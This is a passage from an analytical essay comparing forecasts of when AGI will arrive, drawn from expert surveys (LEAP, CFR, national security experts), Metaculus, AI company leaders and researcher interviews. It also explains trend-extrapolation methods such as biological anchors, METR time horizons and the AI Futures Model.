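These are forecasts of when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, not when it will arrive. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 and thinks her colleagues will then disagree for five years about whether it exists should answer 2050.

LEAP's use of questions like this led to a dispute in late 2025. The institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, noticed that the institute had actually asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid", over "moderate" or "slow", as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. That percentage can differ greatly from the probability of rapid progress, just as a candidate expected to get 23% of the vote may have almost no chance of winning.

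Bouchard persuaded the blogger titotal to take up the point. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that the report had run together:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is the panel to choose "rapid" more often than the alternatives?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The institute asked the third question, described the second in a footnote and presented the answers in the main text as if it had asked the first. Someone who reasons perfectly can still give quite different answers to these questions. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if it happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. They should then give a 36% chance that the panel chooses "rapid" (23% × 90% + 77% × 20%).

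The institute corrected the report and its launch post. In the corrected text, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But the correction doesn't establish how panelists understood the question. It came with more than three pages of scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

Ezra Karger, who leads the research, defended the format on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, and the panel's vote gives the institute something to score forecasts against. He also thinks it useful to separate a stubborn expert's own opinion from what that expert expects others to say. He pointed out that the report's main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, so one flawed question out of 18 doesn't overturn them. titotal accepted this, but replied that only a handful of the 18 questions were about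 AI progress in general, which is what most readers want to know about. titotal would ask panelists for their own probability and then, separately, for a prediction about the panel that the institute can score. That seems clearly right, since it would add only a question or two.

The AGI question is better because forecasters answer it with a probability, but readers still have to guess how long the panel would take to recognize AGI. The vote is also mostly hypothetical, because the institute has promised at least three years of surveys and there may be no panel to ask in 2050. A prize for accuracy also gives little incentive to anyone forecasting that far ahead.

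### Economists and other professions

In LEAP, people from different professions answer the same questions at the same time, which gives an unusual chance to compare them. In the first three surveys, the institute found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, company employees and policy researchers, few of them statistically significant. Differences between individuals were much larger, accounting for about half of the total variation in forecasts. Each person's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

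This is some evidence against the idea that economists expect slow progress because they are economists, but it isn't conclusive. Each group had between 68 and 119 people, so the institute could have missed a modest difference, and these surveys came before the one about AGI. Economists who agree to answer questions about AI every month may also have more in common with the panel's computer scientists than with most economists.

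In a separate study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it. Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts would choose each of three descriptions as the best fit for AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" description, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and its robots can help in any home or factory. The table gives the average probabilities.

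| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The economists therefore gave about a one-in-seven chance of something close to human-level AI by the end of 2030. They seem to have taken the possibility seriously, and they were slightly less skeptical than the superforecasters.

Even the "slow" description includes AI that can do half of all freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and robots that load dishwashers in some homes. A commenter on titotal's post put the chance of AI reaching this level by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand, while some LEAP panelists thought AI had already reached it. Both would have had to answer "slow", so a high figure in that column might come from people who expect very little or from people who think AI is already this capable.

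The economists disagree with much of the AI industry mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy. They expected growth of about 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, or 3.5% if AI progress up to 2030 was rapid. The AI experts expected 5.3% in the rapid case. The economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 in the rapid case, with AI causing about half of the drop, or roughly 10 million lost jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that LEAP's experts gave a median forecast of 5% growth in advanced economies when the institute asked them a similar question in June and July 2026.

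Karger and colleagues calculated that experts disagree about the economy in 2050 mostly because they disagree about the effects of capable AI, and less about how fast AI will improve. So an economist who says AI won't transform the economy before 2050 may still expect AGI in 2035, but think that regulation, slow adoption and shortages of other inputs will hold growth back.

### How superforecasters have moved

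The institute had earlier asked superforecasters about AGI in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and ended just before the release of ChatGPT. Superforecasters and experts debated threats to humanity in teams and wrote up their arguments. One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance by 2030, about 21% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100.

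The comparison is imperfect because one forecast used Bostrom's opinion as its test for AGI and the other used a vote of the LEAP panel, and the two groups of superforecasters weren't identical. In 2026, the superforecasters' two medians implied about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, nearly double what the earlier group had given for 2050. The chance of AGI by 2100 hardly moved, from 75% to 80%. Most superforecasters in 2022 already thought AGI would probably arrive this century, but the 2026 group expected it sooner.

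Forecasts have kept changing since LEAP began. In its first survey and again in spring 2026, panelists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts in the first three surveys, but by spring 2026 they expected some milestones sooner than the experts did. One was AI that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours, which superforecasters expected in 2028 and experts in 2030.

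### Metaculus

Forecasters on the public platform Metaculus give much earlier dates than LEAP's superforecasters. In late July 2026, their median forecast for the first "general AI system" was November 2030, with about 1,800 people taking part. For a "weakly general" system, it was September 2027.

These are different events from LEAP's AGI. The general system has to pass a Turing test (convincing judges that it is human), show skill at robotics, and score highly on two benchmarks, one of exam questions and one of programming problems. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, a system could meet all these criteria and still not be able to replace human workers. The robotics requirement makes the criteria harder to meet than LEAP's in one way, but they don't require the system to do the work of almost every office profession better than 90% of the people in it.

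The weaker system must do tasks that most college graduates could do easily. These include solving the math section of the SAT, a college admissions test, from a picture, and exploring all 24 rooms of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The same system must do all of them and be able to explain itself. The question could stay open even if a company had an AI that did most of its accounting and programming, perhaps because nobody had tried that AI on the game.

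Metaculus dates can also move quickly. The median for the general system was April 2033 in February 2026, according to a copy of the question page kept by the Longterm Wiki. Over the next five months, it moved almost two and a half years earlier. The median for the weaker system was 2050 in early 2020, later October 2042, and January 2026 by the time The Decoder published *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. That month passed with the question still open, and the median has since moved later.

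Anyone can join Metaculus, and people who forecast AGI there are presumably more interested in it than most. This may make their forecasts earlier, as it may in surveys of AI safety researchers. The easier criteria probably matter too, but no survey has asked the same people about both definitions, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributes to the gap of more than two decades.

### Foreign policy and national security experts

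Two surveys in 2026 questioned people who advise or work for governments. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June from people recruited among its own members and through partner institutes abroad. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 84% of those who gave a location were in North America and 41% of those who gave an age were 65 or older. Only 39% rated themselves as familiar with technical developments in AI.

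CFR's survey, *AI and the Next Global Order*, doesn't ask when AGI will arrive, so it provides almost no evidence about timing. It told respondents that AI would have "advanced considerably" by 2035 and asked who would then be able to build the most advanced systems. Forty-six percent expected only a few actors to be able to, and 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens. CFR suggests that the first group expects progress to keep depending on ever larger and more expensive models, while the second expects breakthroughs that make advanced AI cheap. That is a reasonable guess, but someone who expects AGI in 2030 could belong to either group.

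National security experts did give dates, and they were early. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. They defined AGI-like systems as having "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains". The median best guess was 2032, and 80% of respondents named a year no later than 2035. (This is a share of respondents, not an 80% probability of AGI by 2035.) The median date for systems well beyond human level was 2038, though twenty people said AI would never reach that level. Respondents were evenly split on whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, with 39% confident and 39% skeptical.

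The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks and referrals from other respondents, and they caution that this may have favored people with a strong interest in AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe, supported the survey. Some respondents objected to the question itself. One wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI [artificial superintelligence] are useful constructs to inform policy."

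LEAP's experts answered in the same spring, yet their 50% date was about 25 years later. The definition may explain a good part of the gap. "Human-level knowledge and intelligence" comes with no test, and a respondent could easily apply it to a system that knows as much as an expert in every field but can't yet do the expert's job unsupervised. LEAP also asked panelists to consider separately whether AGI would arrive at all, and counted it as having arrived only when their colleagues agreed that it had. Working in policy probably doesn't explain the gap, because LEAP's policy researchers had answered earlier questions much like the rest of the panel.

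Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their dates "sit close to the professional forecasting community's predictions". They cite the AI Futures Project, whose members are known for early dates, and the Metaculus question about weakly general AI, which has a much lower threshold and a median five years earlier than theirs. LEAP's superforecasters gave 2047, conditional on AGI arriving this century.

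## Do people inside AI companies expect it sooner than academics?

People inside AI companies probably do expect human-level AI sooner than academics, but nobody seems to have asked large numbers of both groups for a date using the same wording. In LEAP's first three surveys, company employees and computer scientists gave similar forecasts, but none of those forecasts was a date for AGI.

The most detailed comparison is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Each talked for 40 to 60 minutes about whether AI would automate AI research and what might follow. None of the 14 prepared questions called for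 a year as an answer, so the study shows how company and academic researchers think about the path to very capable AI, but not how many years apart their forecasts are.

### Agreement about the risk

Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of them worried less about a particular harm than about everything speeding up, including harms that AI already makes possible. Seventeen described much the same sequence, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research under human direction, and finally does research alone.

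Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth, often because computing power or data might run short. People can consider something an urgent risk without expecting it soon, or even thinking it likely.

### Disagreement about the path

In interviews reported in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), researchers at AI companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Of the 21 interviewees who gave a clear opinion, 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers.

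One company researcher extrapolated from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete and had been doubling about every four months since 2024. The researcher said that perhaps five more doublings would bring AI to tasks that take a person 40 hours, and that "you can put it on a calendar". At that rate, five doublings would take 20 months, ending in spring 2027. This is about the closest the interviews come to a date, and it is for week-long tasks rather than human-level AI.

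Someone can doubt that AI will make the greatest discoveries and still expect it to do a good deal of research soon. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a whole field. Experts can't reliably recognize such ideas in advance, so it is hard to train an AI to find them. But the student expected AI to discover significantly more efficient ways of training models within a year or two.

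Some people held views that were unusual for their workplace. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected gradual change rather than a sudden takeoff.

The interviewees also had explanations for the divide. A former company researcher said that people inside had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Academics said that researchers in their culture are expected to criticize, and that decades of broken promises about AI have made them wary. A PhD student said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Companies have a financial reason to sound confident, but if the student is right, academics also have a professional reason to sound skeptical.

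A professor in China said that people there mostly consider an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies just want to make money from applications. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, people who had studied in China gave much earlier dates for HLMI than those who had studied in the United States. Both could be true, since machines could learn to do every task without an intelligence explosion. However, one professor's impression is weak evidence about a whole country.

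### How far to trust 25 interviews

Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed, and 14% agreed. They found ten of the participants through professional contacts or other interviewees' recommendations, and another seven by searching for papers on subjects such as self-improving AI. The academics in the study had therefore probably thought about the question more than most academics, so the real gap between academics and company researchers may be wider than the one found in the interviews. It may also be narrower, if the company researchers who agreed to talk were unusually interested in self-improvement.

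Field alone sorted the interviewees' remarks into themes, so no second person could catch a doubtful reading. For the charts comparing the groups, the team had the AI model Claude classify each person's position. There were seven company researchers, so reclassifying one would change that group's result by 14 percentage points. Field and colleagues do not claim to have found either group's consensus.

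### What company leaders have said

The heads of AI companies do give dates, though for different events. The table converts their forecasts into calendar years.

| Speaker and date of forecast | Event | Time given | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), by April 2025 | AGI | Within President Trump's term | By January 2029 |
| Altman, September 2025 | AI that surpasses human intelligence | By 2030 | By 2030 |
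| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), January 2025 | AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" | Two to three years | 2027–2028 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "Powerful AI" | Possibly as little as one to two years, possibly much longer | 2027–2028 or later |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), April 2025 | AGI, with all human cognitive abilities | Maybe five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| Hassabis, talk published June 2026 | AGI | 2030, give or take a year | 2029–2031 |
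| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI, with all human cognitive abilities | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

Hassabis, who said "I'm updating nearer and nearer," has moved his forecast the most. Over three forecasts spanning 18 months, the near end of his range moved a year and a half earlier and the far end more than five years earlier. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, recorded the first, and McDowell (2026) published the second, from a talk at Stanford. The third comes from a *Wall Street Journal* profile, which Kanchwala (2026) summarizes in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

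His definition of AGI is demanding. He would test an AI by giving it only knowledge available in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. In April 2025 he expected AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems soon, but thought AGI should also be able to come up with equally interesting problems. He complained that others had loosened the definition of AGI, partly to raise money.

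Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind day to day. In August 2026, he and Pichai announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become its chair and Koray Kavukcuoglu would lead it. Hassabis told staff that he felt AGI was "close at hand". Kavukcuoglu doesn't appear to have published a date for AGI.

Amodei's dates have hardly moved. In January 2025 he said two to three years, and a year later he said one to two. But the later forecast is much more hedged. *The Adolescence of Technology* says that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but might be considerably further off. These are the earliest dates he takes seriously, not a median, and he doesn't say how likely they are. Semafor opened its report on the essay by saying that such AI "could be two years away", which leaves out the possibility of a much longer wait.

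Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction, but argues that the prediction was too vague, needed earlier milestones that people could check, and was unlikely to come true.

Altman's view is the hardest to determine. Perrigo mentioned Altman's first forecast in a question to Hassabis, and *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the second. In early 2026 Altman told *Forbes* that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs, according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

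Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI, which the company defines as AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. Altman promised far more capable models soon in an interview with Axios (2026), but gave no new year for AGI in the published preview. He plainly sounds more confident than he did in 2025, but there is no way to turn that into a number of years.

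All three leaders' latest dates are 2030 or earlier, though Amodei allows for a much longer wait. The machine learning researchers' estimate of 2047 is much later, but it dates from 2023 and is for HLMI, which includes physical work.

### The employees' statement

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needs them. Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Field reports that Anthropic and OpenAI formally endorsed it.

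The statement signed by more than a thousand insiders has only one sentence about timing, which says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The statement gives no date or probability and does not mention AGI, though news of it could easily leave the impression that the signatories had forecast AGI within a year or two. They describe what the companies believe rather than giving their own forecast, and add that it is hard to predict how much automated research would speed up progress. People could sign the statement, or favor a slowdown in a survey, without expecting automated research soon.

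Some signatories went further in personal comments. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote that the leading labs are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, called the recent pace of progress "a shock" even after three years of evaluating AI. His surprise suggests that working at an AI company doesn't necessarily make the next few years easy to predict.

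### Inside knowledge or self-interest?

Company staff have evidence that outsiders lack. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and five days later it revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof for a Millennium Prize problem. Employees who knew about the proof had good reason to expect more from AI than people who had only used Astra.

But an early look at the next model may not give insiders much of an advantage. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that the public gets access to roughly what the leading labs have within a few months. If he is right, academics should see most of the same evidence within the year, so early access can't explain why one researcher expects AGI in 2028 and another in 2050. It also doesn't show whether steady improvement will eventually produce the kind of original idea the PhD student had in mind.

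Staff can also see how much AI speeds up their own company's work, which the public can't learn just by using a new model. Anthropic says its engineers write eight times as many lines of code with AI, though it warns that they probably aren't eight times as productive. Researchers who see which projects now finish early can judge the real gain better than someone who has only the published figure. Their advantage would grow if companies stopped releasing their best systems. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research mostly for internal use.

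There are also strong reasons to discount insiders' forecasts. Altman has asked the public to "take our word for it" about coming models, but he benefits from being believed. Hassabis, who has the same conflict of interest, thinks some of his peers sound "way too certain" and may be trying to raise money.

Self-interest doesn't explain everything, though. The researchers in Field's study spoke anonymously, so they had little to gain by exaggerating, and most of those at the companies still thought the path was clear. The employees' statement is more ambiguous. Asking for the means to slow down seems unlikely to attract investors, but signing takes little effort, and saying a company may be close to automating research is also good advertising for it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complains that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite.

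Quitting is more convincing because it means giving up a job. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing both it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon evidently believed this, but could still be wrong.

Company staff may expect human-level AI sooner more because of who joins the companies than because of salesmanship. Some interviewees said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies. That alone would make company staff's forecasts earlier, even if they had learned nothing on the job.

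The best way to separate these explanations would be to track people's forecasts as they change jobs. Suppose Lena leaves a university for an AI company. If she already gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030 before she was hired, selection explains her early date. If her date was 2040 but moves earlier after she sees unreleased results, and her former colleagues' dates also move earlier once those results are public, she probably learned something real. If her date moves earlier without such evidence, then later again when she leaves, the company's culture or her own interests are the more likely cause.

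Former employees provide a rough test of whether inside knowledge affects forecasts, because they have worked inside AI companies but have less reason to promote them. The four in Field's study had mixed views, but four people are too few to support a conclusion, and some may have left because they were already skeptical.

Another test is to show outsiders the companies' evidence. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic did this, and the number of safety researchers who then moved their forecasts earlier suggests that companies have information that matters. It would be stronger evidence if skeptical academics saw the same data and moved their forecasts as far.

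Companies and universities could also have staff make sealed forecasts of what AI will be able to do in six months. If company staff were consistently more accurate, that would be good evidence of inside knowledge, at least about the near future. Field suggests that the US government regularly interview company researchers anonymously, to learn what they expect rather than what their employers say in public. Interviewers could ask academics the same questions, and this time ask both groups for probabilities by year.

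## How do forecasters calculate a date from trends?

The company researcher who said "you can put it on a calendar" was extending a trend until it reached a chosen level. Forecasters have done this with computing power, the length of tasks that AI can complete and, most recently, how much AI speeds up its own development. Anyone can check the arithmetic, so when two calculated dates differ, readers can usually find the assumption that explains the difference.

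### Computing power and base rates

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a very capable AI by comparing it with quantities from biology. The method became known as biological anchors. One anchor was the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood. A far larger one was all the computation nervous systems have done in the history of evolution. Estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain fell between the two.

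The predicted date is the first year in which this product reaches the required amount:

money available for one training run × computation per dollar × efficiency of algorithms compared with 2020

Forecasters use a measure called effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Cotra wasn't sure which anchor was right, so she spread probability over all of them. Her median date was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's review of forecasting methods.

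Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with what happened. Cotra's forecasts of company spending and the price of computation were close, and together they more or less predicted the boom in data centers. But Cotra assumed that the efficiency of algorithms would grow by about 30% a year, and it grew by about 200%, tripling every year. Over ten years, 30% growth multiplies efficiency by 14, while tripling multiplies it by 59,000. Cotra had warned readers about this input: "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

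Misjudging how fast algorithms improve can shift the forecast date by years. Suppose human-level AI needs a trillion times more effective compute than today's systems use, and training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the recent rate in Astral Codex Ten's comparison. If algorithms also triple in efficiency every year, effective compute reaches the target in just under 12 years. If they improve by 30% a year, it takes 18. Cotra's personal median had already moved to about 2040 by 2022.

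Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, tried something quite different in 2021. Davidson asked what to expect if all you knew about AI was how long people had been trying to build it. Treat each year since the field began in 1956 as one attempt. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is then

1 ÷ (failed attempts so far + a number for how hard the problem looked at the start)

One of Davidson's main choices for the second number is 300. This gives a 1 in 364 chance of success in the year after 2020, and about a 4% chance by 2036. Davidson also counted attempts by the amount of research or computing instead of by years. Both have grown quickly, so this method puts more attempts in the near future, and the central estimate was 8% by 2036.

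The method is a useful starting point for someone who distrusts every argument about how AI works, but it ignores what AI can do. In the version that counts years, the year of ChatGPT's release is one more year without human-level AI, so it slightly lowers the estimated chance of success in the following year.

Davidson later built a much more detailed model, which divided AI research into many tasks and had AI take them over as effective compute grew. Progress therefore sped up well before AI could do everything. With Davidson's original settings, the model gave AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson assumed, and with the newer data the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project.

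The group also describes a much cruder calculation. In late 2025 the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, and it was growing about fourfold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. The forecasters admit this extrapolation is somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology industry leveled off, but they give it some weight because AI could in principle do everything.

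### Extending the time horizon

Few recent forecasts start from the brain, because METR's time horizons now measure more directly what AI can do. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. A model's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve shows a 50% and an 80% chance of success. The 80% horizon is always much shorter, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls it more useful for deciding how much work to give an AI without checking the result.

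The date on which AI reaches some longer horizon is

today + doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go. In May 2026 the 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours. If AI could take over a company's programming once its horizon reached a working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon would have to become 645 times longer, which takes 9.3 doublings. AI would reach that point in mid-2029 at four months per doubling, or in late 2031 at seven months, the rate METR originally reported.

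The table repeats the calculation for other targets. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Target for the 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Every 4 months | Every 7 months | 4 months, then shrinking by 10% each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 3.7 | August 2027 | July 2028 | June 2027 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | April 2028 | September 2029 | November 2027 |
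| Working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 | June 2028 |
| Three working years | 10.9 | January 2030 | September 2032 | August 2028 |
| A century of work | 16.0 | September 2031 | September 2035 | February 2029 |

Tripling the target horizon from one year to three adds only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate. But nobody knows which target to use. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project called this a huge weakness of the method and said it wasn't clear that any finite horizon would be enough.

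The doubling time matters more, especially if it is changing. The last column assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The dates bunch together because the intervals (4 months, 3.6, 3.24 and so on) never add up to more than 40 months, so AI could do tasks of any length by September 2029. It is reasonable to expect something like this if AI will one day be better than people at tasks of every length, because its horizon would have to become infinite at some point, and steady doubling never gets it there. But the argument doesn't establish when the doubling time starts to shrink or how fast. The 10% is invented, and a real trend of that size would be hard to spot because the difference between a four-month doubling and a 3.6-month one is well within the noise.

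Progress has sped up at least once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best score grew about 90% faster from April 2024 than in the previous two years, and that METR's horizons began growing about 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes came roughly when companies began training models to reason at length. They could be part of a continuing acceleration, or a single increase caused by one new training method. *METR Time Horizons* estimates a recent doubling time of 3.5 months, equal to about tenfold growth a year, but also plots a path on which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026.

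METR's measurements are also getting harder to make. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, which changed the growth trend somewhat. Even the larger set has few very long tasks. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the longest takes a person 30 hours, so a 50% horizon of 40 hours is beyond the range these tasks can measure. A target of one working year is more than 60 times as long as the longest task. All of the tasks also have clear criteria for success, which a year of real work at a company usually lacks.

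### The AI Futures Model

A straight line on METR's chart leaves out the reasons for growth. Growth could slow if companies run short of chips, electricity or money, or speed up if AI helps with AI research. The AI Futures Project's model, published in December 2025, includes both effects.

The model first estimates when an Automated Coder will arrive, which is the group's term for AI so good at programming that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In the original version, the forecaster chooses the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the model calculates how much effective compute that takes. It then projects when a leading company will have that much, given expected growth in chips, staff and AI's own help with research.

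Besides programming, research involves choosing which questions to pursue, picking experiments and learning from the results. The group calls skill at this "research taste". Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, and better taste helps it learn more from each one. An AI counts as a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) when it can automate coding and its taste matches that of the best human researcher. The time from the Automated Coder to SAR depends on how good AI's taste is by then, how quickly it improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the company down.

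The last part of the model is a feedback loop in which AI with better research taste builds AI with even better taste. But good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last. If it doesn't, progress slows until the company gets more chips. In the group's simulations, going from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes between a few months and many years.

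Forecasters run the model many times with settings drawn at random from ranges they consider plausible, which produces a spread of dates. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of the settings and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, so that the result no longer depended entirely on METR's tasks. One uses company revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so they track the uplift minus one.

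In August 2026, for example, Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, thought that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The least reliable input is the present uplift. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff asked in April 2026 gave an average of 4. The same calculation gives May 2029 if it starts from 1.2 and September 2027 if it starts from 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, for the higher figure to be right, AI would have to be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical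 employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and sitting in meetings. Redwood considered this very unlikely.

All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. It is only a weak reason, because he and his colleagues guessed many of the settings and concede that they may have been unconsciously biased towards values that confirmed what they already thought. Lifland had also seen the result of the simple uplift calculation before he chose his settings for it.

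### Why the authors' dates moved

The year in the title of the group's *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, was closer to the authors' single most likely year than to their median forecast, though many people took it as the median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, explained on publication that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The post suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, with about a one-in-five chance of things going even faster. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to the top of the *AI 2027* page to correct the misunderstanding.

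The table gives medians from the two authors who have published them throughout. The event being forecast changes twice, so only the middle three rows are directly comparable.

| Published | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 | |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 | New model, with less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
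| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; for Kokotajlo, also a lower target |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added as methods |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The AI Futures Project says the first change came more from rebuilding the model than from new evidence. The old model assumed that AI would speed up research a good deal even before it could do all the coding. The new one assumed a smaller early speedup, and the median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later.

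Three months later, the forecasters moved their dates earlier again in response to new data. According to the *Q1 2026 timelines update*, both had been assuming that time horizons doubled every five and a half months. Kokotajlo changed this to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his target for the 80% horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By the arithmetic above, the lower target makes his date about half a year earlier.

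By August, Kokotajlo had another reason for an early date. The group had been comparing the pace of events with its scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. At the higher pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

Lifland and Kokotajlo used the same model, and their medians were about two years apart, but their uncertainty differed far more. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070. Brendan Halstead, who joined them for the August forecast, had a median of January 2029 and reached 90% at January 2050. Lifland had moved his dates later than the model's output, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. Since August, their forecasts have also been conditional on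 AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed pause would not count against them.

### What METR found at Anthropic

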